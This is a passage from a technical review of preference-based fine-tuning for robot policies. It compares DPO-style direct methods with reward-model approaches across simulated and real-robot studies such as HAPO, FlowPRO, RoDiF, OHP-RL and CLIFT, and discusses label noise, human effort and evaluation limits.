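| Cheetah | 202 | 313 | 276 | 622 |
| Walker | 242 | 232 | 254 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 309 | 379 | 631 | 847 |
| Point moving through a maze | 16 | 102 | 337 | 571 |

DPPO had outscored the reward-model baselines on D4RL, but here it scored lower than OPRL on all four bodies and lower than LiRE on three. Staying close to preferred segments presumably works well when the recordings include good behaviour, as many of the D4RL datasets do, and badly when even the preferred segments are poor. D4RL may also be a weak test of preference learning. Yang and colleagues avoided its locomotion tasks because offline reinforcement learning can do well there even with the wrong reward. However, DPPO scored about 75 on two pen datasets with human labels, while LiRE scored 4.5 and 14.

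Yang and colleagues tested the value of their preference loss by keeping the representations but training a separate Bradley–Terry reward model to guide the second stage. Average returns fell from 622 to 537 for the cheetah and from 847 to 714 for the quadruped. Most of the method's lead over LiRE and OPRL remained, so learning about the environment in advance seems to matter more than avoiding a separate reward model.

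They also simulated labelling errors by flipping labels at random. With 20% flipped, returns for the quadruped fell only gradually and stayed above those of the best competing method. Random flips are easier to overcome than a consistent bias, such as an annotator's preference for fast but unstable walking, because more labels would not correct the bias. Reducing the number of pairs from 2,000 to 200 lowered returns by about 10%.

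All these results are offline. Yang and colleagues also extend the method to online learning but call those results preliminary.

### Demonstrations first, preferences second

Real robots rarely start by acting at random, since a person can usually show them roughly what to do. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) combines such demonstrations with online preference learning. Its algorithm, BRIDGE, first imitates expert demonstrations (behavioural cloning). It then limits online learning to a set of policies that behave similarly to the imitation and very probably include the expert's own. In each round, BRIDGE picks the two policies whose comparison would be most informative, runs both and collects a preference between them.

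Macuglia and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over all online rounds. The bound grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round falls over time. For a fixed number of rounds, the bound approaches zero as the number of demonstrations increases. With 200 rounds, increasing the demonstrations from 200 to 20,000 reduces the bound by roughly nine tenths, ignoring logarithmic factors.

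When demonstrations far outnumber rounds, though, the guarantee is little evidence that preferences help, because every policy in the set is then nearly as good as the expert and even a random choice from it would have low regret. The proof also assumes a finite number of states, demonstrations from an optimal expert, and trajectory scores that are weighted sums of known features.

Macuglia and colleagues tested BRIDGE on two small artificial problems and two tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Reacher, in which an arm moves to a target, and Ant, in which a four-legged robot walks. Across 20 runs of each, BRIDGE had lower total regret than both behavioural cloning alone and an online preference method that started without demonstrations. Performance depended heavily on the features and on the size of the set of policies, which can exclude the best policy if it is too small.

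BRIDGE ran online, but it isn't a direct method, because it learns the weights of a linear score from the preferences and uses them to choose policies. The paper calls its setting reward-free because nobody supplies a true reward. The online baseline also learns such a score, so the experiments measure the value of demonstrations and don't test whether doing without a reward model helps.

### A direct method against PEBBLE, both online

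Of these studies, only that of Cho and colleagues compares an online direct method, PPL, with an online reward-model-based one, PEBBLE, on equal numbers of labels. They ran PPL on five MetaWorld tasks with the same total number of labels per task as PEBBLE. Every 1,000 steps, PPL collected new trajectories, compared segments from the latest policy with segments from one of the previous 25, and updated the policy on all the labels so far. The program could always record which policy had produced each segment. PPL also no longer needed the λ correction, because new data revealed any drift towards bad actions.

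PPL reached success rates comparable to PEBBLE's with 8.8% as many parameters. It also started from scratch, whereas PEBBLE began with unsupervised exploration. This is decent evidence that a direct method can learn a simulated manipulation task online without a reward model or a value function.

This comparison is much weaker evidence about which family makes better use of labels. PPL's labels came from an expert policy's estimates of regret, which take into account where an action leads. PEBBLE ran in its standard benchmark code, where the simulated annotator normally compares total reward, so PPL probably learned from more informative labels. PPL also spread its queries throughout training, while PEBBLE makes most of its queries early. Finally, the two methods selected queries differently. Cho and colleagues found online learning quite sensitive to that choice, so it could have decided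 the result in either method's favour.

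## Real robots and vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the toast on the plate", and outputs movements. Developers usually start with a pre-trained vision-language model, train it on recordings from many robots, and then fine-tune it on a few hundred demonstrations of the target task. The fine-tuned policy often works, but not reliably enough to run unsupervised. Preference learning can use the policy's failures as well as its successes, but collecting the data is harder with real robots than with chatbots or in the simulators used to test PEBBLE and competing methods.

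### What changes on hardware

The DPO derivation requires two behaviours from the same starting state. A language model can meet this requirement by answering the same prompt twice, but after a robot knocks over a cup, someone can only roughly restore the scene for another attempt. Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) point out in *CLIFT* that small differences in object placement, lighting or hardware wear can change how difficult a task is. Each method therefore has to restore the starting state, find a substitute for it, or do without pairs.

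Robot attempts are also slow. Guo and colleagues' online DPO run used about 256,000 samples. At 20 seconds per attempt, one robot running continuously would need about 59 days to make that many attempts, and someone would have to reset the scene each time. Failures can also damage the robot or the objects around it.

The DPO loss also requires the probability of each action being compared, which is hard to calculate for some robot policies. Some models, such as OpenVLA, divide each movement into discrete tokens and give every token a probability, as a language model does. Others, such as π0 and π0.5 from Physical Intelligence, use flow matching, which transforms random noise in about ten small steps into an action chunk, a short sequence of movements lasting a second or so. Diffusion policies remove noise in a similar way. Flow-matching and diffusion policies can easily generate a chunk,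 but neither gives a simple formula for its probability.

### DPO for flow and diffusion policies

The usual solution replaces the probability with a prediction error. In flow matching, training mixes an action chunk $a$ with noise $\epsilon$ to get $a_t=(1-t)\epsilon+ta$, and a network $v_\theta$ learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action. Its average error on a chunk is

$$\ell_\theta(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\|v_\theta(a_t,t,s)-(a-\epsilon)\|^2\right].$$

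A low error means that the policy finds the chunk easy to reproduce, so the error can stand in for the negative log-probability. The implicit reward becomes

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\times\left(\text{reference policy's error on the chunk}-\text{current policy's error}\right),$$

and the rest of DPO stays the same. Suppose the reference policy has an error of 0.30 on both chunks in a pair, and training lowers the error on the winner to 0.20 and raises it on the loser to 0.40. With β = 3.5, the implicit rewards are 0.175 and −0.175, and the predicted preference for the winner is 59%.

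Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, avoid the stand-in by changing what counts as an action. Each denoising step of a diffusion policy draws from a normal distribution whose mean and variance are known. The probability of one step is therefore easy to compute, even though the probability of the final movement is not. RoDiF treats the whole chain of $K$ steps, from the noisy $a^K$ to the finished $a^0$, as one action, and adds up the log-ratios:

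$$\beta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{p_\theta(a^{k-1}|a^k,s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a^{k-1}|a^k,s)}.$$

This formula is exact for the denoising chain, but it needs the intermediate steps. A person's joystick movement has no denoising chain, so the formula suits comparisons between the policy's own attempts. The error-based version works for any recorded movement, including a human correction. Vatsa and colleagues argue that approximating the probability introduces bias into training, but they did not compare the two versions experimentally.

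### Learning from corrections without pairs

When an operator takes over from a robot that is going wrong, the takeover also produces preference data, since it suggests that the robot's behaviour was bad and that the operator's is better. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, use such interventions to fine-tune OpenVLA. Their method, HAPO, runs in a loop of deployment, correction and update. It treats the operator's actions as desirable and the robot's last ten steps before each takeover as undesirable. At the start of each loop, the current policy becomes the new reference policy.

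HAPO's loss follows KTO, so an action needs no partner. If $r$ is an action's log-ratio and $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, the loss on an action is

$$-\lambda_D\,\sigma(r-z_0)\ \text{ if desirable},\qquad -\lambda_U\,\sigma(z_0-r)\ \text{ if undesirable}.$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ account for the distance between movements, which token probabilities do not reflect. Each token stands for a small range of positions, so choosing a token next to the correct one causes a small error, while choosing a distant one may send the arm across the table. HAPO therefore converts the policy's prediction back into a movement and measures its distance from the recorded one. It gives more weight to desirable actions that the policy still gets badly wrong, and to undesirable ones that it still comes close to repeating.

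Four simulated assembly and stacking tasks each used 300 demonstrations and 50 attempts with corrections. The starting policy succeeded 40.5% of the time on average. Imitating the corrections as well as the demonstrations gave 39.0%, KTO without the new weights 43.5%, and HAPO 48.0%. DPO reached only 37.0%, but Xia and colleagues had to create its losing actions by adding random noise to the policy's predictions instead of using real mistakes.

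On a real robot, the task was to fit a square piece onto a stick, with 100 demonstrations and 20 corrected attempts. Success rose from 65% to 85%, and from 25% to 55% when the stick was in unfamiliar places. Each condition had only 20 trials, so the first gain is four extra successes. A simulated test updated the policy after every 20 attempts, and the operator had to intervene less as the policy improved.

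HAPO's rule for labelling mistakes is crude. The real robot takes 20 actions per second, so the ten steps HAPO penalises last half a second. If the operator hesitates before intervening, the mistake may have happened earlier, and HAPO will penalise whatever the robot did afterwards.

### Restoring the scene by hand

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, get real pairs by putting the scene back. When the operator sees an error coming, the procedure is as follows:

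1. The robot rewinds to an earlier position, which the operator chooses. The movement since then becomes the losing trajectory.
2. A virtual-reality headset shows the camera image from that earlier moment, and the operator rearranges the objects to match.
3. The operator steers the robot through the correct movement, which becomes the winning trajectory.

The two trajectories soon reach different states, so only the beginning gives a true pair. To get more pairs, the software computes a smooth path from each state on the losing trajectory to the nearest part of the winning one, and uses that path as the winning action chunk. Most of the winning chunks that train the contrast between good and bad actions are therefore partly computed rather than performed entirely by the operator. Wu and colleagues argue that the computed paths are too short to run into obstacles, and they saw no failures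 that they could trace to these paths.

If DPO makes both behaviours in a pair less probable, as it often does in language models, a robot may start making movements unlike either of them. FlowPRO adds a term that holds both implicit rewards near zero:

$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)\;-\;\frac12\sum_{r\in\{r_w,\,r_l\}}\left[\log\sigma(r)+\log\sigma(-r)\right].$$

A pair with implicit rewards of 1 and −1 has the same gap, 2, as a pair with rewards of −9 and −11, so the DPO term is 0.13 for each. The added term is 1.6 for the first pair and 10 for the second. For a single pair, the whole expression is smallest when the rewards are about 0.76 and −0.76, a predicted preference of 82%, so training does not widen the gap indefinitely. The full loss also includes ordinary imitation of the winning actions, with three times the weight.

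Wu and colleagues tested each part of the loss on a two-armed robot that packs cosmetics containers into a holder. All versions trained for one round of 40 corrections. The last column shows results when the objects started in places the demonstrations never covered.

| Loss | Success, familiar positions | Success, new positions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 13% | 5% |
| DPO with imitation | 87% | 70% |
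| Imitation alone | 90% | 75% |
| DPO with the added term | 88% | 81% |
| All three | 94% | 91% |

Adding plain DPO to imitation learning made the policy slightly worse than imitation learning alone. The rejected movements helped only when training limited how far the policy could move away from them, and they helped most in unfamiliar positions.

After three rounds with π0.5, the full method succeeded more often than imitation of the same kind of corrections with the same mix of old and new data. The success rates were 99% against 93% for packing cosmetics, 99% against 92% for capping a pen, 95% against 89% for inserting a USB plug and 93% against 87% for packing a pencil case. Each figure averages three training runs with 100 attempts each, which is unusually thorough for a real robot. The operator made 90 to 161 corrections per task, in addition to 298 to 773 demonstrations.

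Wu and colleagues call FlowPRO offline because the policy does not train while the robot is moving. But each round collects failures from the latest policy and resets the reference policy, as semi-online DPO does. Packing improved from 94% after one round to 99% after three, but the later rounds also added 60 corrections, so the experiments do not show how much these policy updates matter. Training a policy on 100 corrections of the starting model's failures would have helped separate the two effects.

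Only half of each pair is on-policy, because the loser comes from the current policy and the winner from a person. A person's movements may differ from the policy's in speed and smoothness as well as in correctness, so DPO can separate winners from losers partly by style, as it could in Xu and colleagues' programming experiments.

### When some labels are wrong

Tired operators and disagreements between annotators will produce some wrong preference labels. DPO gives the most weight to pairs where the policy's ranking contradicts the label, so it also gives high weight to mislabelled pairs that the policy ranks correctly.

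RoDiF therefore counts satisfied comparisons instead of trying to satisfy all of them. Let $\Delta_i$ be the winner's log-ratio, as defined above for the denoising chain, minus the loser's. Leaving out a scaling factor, the loss over $N$ comparisons is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(\Delta_i)-(1-\gamma)N\right).$$

In RoDiF, each comparison contributes a soft vote between 0 and 1. The developer sets γ to an estimate of the largest share of labels that could be wrong. With 1,000 comparisons and γ = 0.3, training mostly stops once the votes add up to about 700. Comparisons that the policy strongly contradicts have little influence. If $\Delta_i=-3$, DPO would give the comparison a weight of 0.95, while the slope of its vote in RoDiF is only 0.045.

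Vatsa and colleagues tested this offline, in simulation, with labels they constructed themselves. The five tasks included avoiding obstacles and stacking blocks, and each had one preferred approach, such as passing the obstacles on the left. They sorted 40 to 100 trajectories per task into preferred and not preferred, paired every preferred trajectory with every non-preferred one, and flipped some of the labels at random.

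| Task | Preferred behaviour before training | No labels flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 20% | 88% | 84% |
| Pushing blocks | 20% | 68% | 66% |
| Sorting blocks | 23% | 38% | 33% |
| Aligning a box | 82% | 90% | 86% |
| Stacking blocks | 26% | 52% | 41% |

With clean labels, a standard DPO loss on the same denoising chains did about as well, but it fell behind as more labels were wrong. Training changed how the robot did the task more than whether it succeeded. Success on block pushing fell from 58% to 53% with clean labels, and success on box alignment rose only from 5% to 12%.

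This test favours the method. In two of the tasks, Vatsa and colleagues set γ according to the share of labels they had flipped, which nobody would know in practice. They also flipped pairs independently, whereas a person who puts one trajectory in the wrong group affects every pair that contains it. Such correlated errors are presumably harder for correct labels to outweigh. In the extension to whole trajectories, the state-dependent constants no longer cancel, because the method compares, for example, the winner's tenth action with the loser's tenth, even though the robot is in a different state in each trajectory by then.

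### Pairs from computed scores

Developers can also get preference pairs without asking anyone to compare behaviours. Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *NORA-1.5*, have the policy propose several action chunks for the same recorded camera image. Nobody executes them. A world model, a network that predicts what the camera would see after a given movement, estimates where each chunk would lead, and the score depends on two distances:

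$$\text{score}=-\left(\text{distance from predicted view to goal view}\right)-\tfrac12\left(\text{distance to demonstrated action}\right).$$

The system ranks the chunks by score, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs with the error-based loss for flow matching. The goal view is either the last view in the demonstration or the view a few steps later. The score combines the world model's prediction with closeness to a demonstration, and each compensates for a weakness in the other. The world model learned from limited data and is noisy, while closeness to a demonstration penalises every other good way of doing the task.

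This avoids the problem of unrepeatable scenes, because the policy can propose any number of movements for the same recorded image. It also takes no robot time. But the labels are only as accurate as the world model's predictions, and states that no demonstration reached have no demonstrated action to compare against. Hung and colleagues report that this training improved their model in simulation and on a real Galaxea A1 arm.

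GRAPE (2024) builds pairs of whole trajectories and ranks them by computed scores. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAPE as querying a vision-language model about individual stages of a task to get more detailed labels. GRAPE's loss resembles the DPO loss applied to log-ratios summed over a trajectory.

Two of the studies above tested that loss but not GRAPE's scoring, since their labels came from human interventions. On a real robot, it came 3 to 7 points behind FlowPRO. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the length of the trajectories, since the loss constrains only the sum over all steps, and to memory limits that forced them to leave out some states. In Xia and colleagues' simulated tasks, it barely improved on the starting policy (41.5% against 40.5%), but on their real robot it raised success from 65% to 75%.

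NORA-1.5 and GRAPE fall between reward-model-based and reward-free learning. Neither fits a reward model to preference pairs, and both train the policy with a DPO-style loss. But they use an explicit score to build the pairs, and the policy can exploit errors in that score, as it can in online DPO with a reward model.

### Interventions combined with reinforcement learning

In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) train a Franka robot arm fully online. Their policy starts almost random, with a few successful demonstrations in its memory. An image classifier gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise, and an off-policy reinforcement learning algorithm learns from that reward while the robot works. An operator can take over at any time.

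Whenever this happens, the software stores the operator's action together with the action that the policy had just proposed. The robot never carries out the proposal, so the two form a pair from exactly the same state, and nobody has to reset anything. Training then adds a preference loss to the usual reinforcement learning objective:

$$g(s)\left(\|a-a_{\text{human}}\|-\|a-a_{\text{rejected}}\|\right),$$

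where $a$ is the policy's current action. This pulls the policy towards what the operator did and away from what it had proposed, much like the distance-based loss of An and colleagues.

The gate $g(s)$ sets how much weight the operator's preference gets in each state. In states where the operator intervened, its target is $\sigma(Q(s,a_{\text{human}})-Q(s,a))$, where $Q$ is the learned estimate of future success. Elsewhere, training pushes it towards zero. A clumsy correction therefore loses influence if the policy's own action $a$ comes to have a higher $Q$. It keeps some influence because the total reward for an attempt is at most 1. Leaving aside the bonus for varied behaviour, the two estimates can differ by at most about 1, which keeps the target between 0.27 and 0.73.

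| Method | Pressing a bell | Pushing a ball | Moving a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of corrections (HG-DAgger) | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning with corrections as extra data (HIL-SERL) | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| Reinforcement learning with imitation of corrections (SILRI) | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

These success rates were measured after training, without human help. On the sandbag task, OHP-RL and SILRI performed almost equally well. But when the operator only moved the arm to safety instead of showing it how to proceed, SILRI's success rate fell to 30% and OHP-RL's to 52%. This suggests that a preference loss tolerates vague corrections better than imitation does.

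Without the reinforcement learning objective, the preference loss achieved only 34% on the bell, the easiest task. FlowPRO did very well without any reward, but the starting points probably explain much of the difference. FlowPRO corrects a large pre-trained policy already trained on hundreds of demonstrations of the task, while Mo and colleagues' policy has to learn most of the task by itself. The result also does not favour reward models fitted to preferences, because the classifier supplies information about success that the interventions do not contain.

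### Reward models built from human comparisons

Torne and colleagues keep the reward model but change what they ask annotators. If one attempt picks up the toast with bare gripper fingers and another uses the spatula but drops it, an annotator can't easily say which is better overall. Freeform preference learning lets annotators name the qualities that matter, such as speed, hygiene or smoothness, and compare the two videos on each. For some tasks, the researchers fixed the list of qualities in advance.

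A single reward model, based on a vision-language model, takes the name of a quality as input and scores the attempt on it. The reward model is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, summed over the qualities. The policy, a fine-tuned π0.5, then learns to imitate every recorded attempt, good or bad, with that attempt's scores included in the instruction. In use, the instruction specifies high scores. The procedure then repeats with new attempts.

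The table shows success over 20 attempts per method on a Franka arm. The method in the second row uses one overall preference per pair, but about as many labels in total as the method in the last row. Folding shorts is the exception, because collecting that many labels would have taken too long.

| Training | Setting a table | Plating toast | Folding shorts | Cube into a chosen bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
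| Imitation, plus successful attempts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% |
| Reward model, one overall preference | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% |
| Reward model, several qualities | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% |

The bowl task favours the last method because the other two give the user no way to ask for a particular bowl. Excluding that task, the last method still averages 73%, against about 40% for each of the other two. This is good evidence that more detailed feedback helps, but not that a reward model is necessary, since both preference methods had one.

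Annotators compared between 239 and 325 pairs of videos per task. Each label took about half as long as a single overall preference, because annotators watched the videos once and answered several questions. With five qualities, a pair took about 2.7 times as long as it would with a single overall preference. As the policy improved, annotators moved from judging whether the robot had folded the shorts to judging wrinkles.

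CLIFT needs even fewer comparisons. Chen and colleagues worked with Gemini Robotics On-Device, a Google DeepMind model that outside users can fine-tune only by submitting examples to a service. They cannot see its weights, probabilities or gradients, which rules out DPO and most reinforcement learning. CLIFT puts the feedback into the training examples instead:

1. One expert compares 100 pairs of attempts, drawn from three humanoid tasks together.
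2. GPT-5.5 reads a written description of good and bad progress and proposes 12 different sequences of scores for each attempt. The software keeps the sequences that agree best with the expert.
3. A smaller model learns to reproduce those scores and becomes the reward model for all three tasks.
4. For every chunk of a new attempt, the software looks for similar camera views in other attempts. If the chunk's return is in the top 30% of what followed from those views, it gets the label "positive", and otherwise "negative".
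5. The service fine-tunes the model on the labelled chunks, and the robot then runs with the "positive" label in its instruction.

Step 4 is another substitute for replaying the scene. It also allows the policy to learn from the good parts of failed attempts.

After two cycles of 100 attempts per task, success on a Unitree G1 humanoid rose from 93% to 100% for packing a box, from 70% to 98% for inserting a bottle into a carrier, and from 53% to 96% for passing a plate between hands. Success was measured by a fixed criterion rather than by the reward model's scores. However, the gains depend on a small set of starting layouts, 5 to 10 per task, which were used for both practice and testing.

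The 100 human comparisons used about 200 attempts, so most attempts appeared in only one comparison. The software had 12 sequences for each attempt, so it could choose among 144 combinations for each pair and would nearly always find one that agreed with the expert. Agreement on those pairs is therefore weak evidence that the scores match the expert's standards. Most of the detail must come from GPT-5.5 and the written descriptions rather than the comparisons, but Chen and colleagues did not test the method without the comparisons.

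### Human effort, safety and reuse

| Method | When the policy trains | Human feedback after the demonstrations | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAPO | Between batches of attempts | 20 corrected attempts on the real task | One real task; simulation |
| FlowPRO | Between three rounds | 90 to 161 corrections per task | Two-armed robot, four tasks |
| RoDiF | Offline | None; constructed labels | Simulation, five tasks |
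| NORA-1.5 | On pairs ranked in advance | None; computed scores | Simulation; Galaxea A1 arm |
| OHP-RL | Continuously | Interventions throughout, total not given | Franka arm, three tasks |
| Freeform preferences | Between rounds | 239 to 325 compared pairs per task | Franka arm, four tasks |
| CLIFT | Between two cycles | 100 compared pairs for three tasks | Humanoid, three tasks |

Counting labels underestimates the human work involved. CLIFT's comparisons would take about an afternoon, but its training also used six hours of demonstrations and 600 attempts, each of which required resetting the scene. A FlowPRO correction takes more effort than a comparison because the operator has to notice the error, rearrange the objects and perform the movement. Online preference learning in language is limited by the supply of human judgements, whereas with robots people seem to spend more time running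 and supervising attempts than judging them.

Interventions have a clear safety advantage because the operator can stop a bad movement before it does harm. Annotators compare videos only after the robot has moved, but they can do this at any time, and nobody has to watch one robot continuously. Reinforcement learning from a nearly random policy probably puts the hardware at most risk, even with an operator ready to step in. Ranking movements that the robot never makes, as NORA-1.5 does, carries no physical risk. None of the studies reports counts of collisions or breakages during training, so these judgements are inferred from how the methods work.

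Interventions also tend to miss minor flaws. An operator takes over when something is going wrong, but is unlikely to do so because the robot is a little slow or leaves a crease in the shorts. Comparisons can capture these differences.

A reward model is easier to reuse than corrections. CLIFT's reward model scored hundreds of new attempts without further labels, and sharing it across three tasks spread the effort of collecting comparisons. But each task still needed its own written description, and nobody tested the model on a task it had not been trained on. Corrections can also be reused. FlowPRO keeps old ones in the training mix so that earlier mistakes do not return, and another policy for the same robot could imitate the winning movements. The losing movements will probably become less useful as policies stop making those mistakes.

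### Why the success rates do not give a ranking

FlowPRO's 99% and OHP-RL's 68% come from different robots, one packing rigid containers and the other moving a sandbag that changes shape. The number of trials per figure ranges from 20 to 300. With 20 trials and a true success rate of 70%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

The starting model may affect performance more than the training method does. Chen and colleagues also applied CLIFT to π0.5, using the same demonstrations and reward model. On the box task, π0.5 rose from 59% to 76%, while the Gemini model had started at 93%. Before preference training, the two models were 34 percentage points apart, twice as much as π0.5 gained.

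FlowPRO comes closest to a controlled comparison. Wu and colleagues trained a second policy on the same corrections by labelling actions as improved or not, much as CLIFT does, and it scored 2 to 7 points lower than the first. Both policies took their labels from the operator's corrections, so this compares two ways of using the same signal. Comparing the families would require training a direct method and a reward-model-based one on the same robot, from the same starting policy and the same human comparisons, which none of these studies did.
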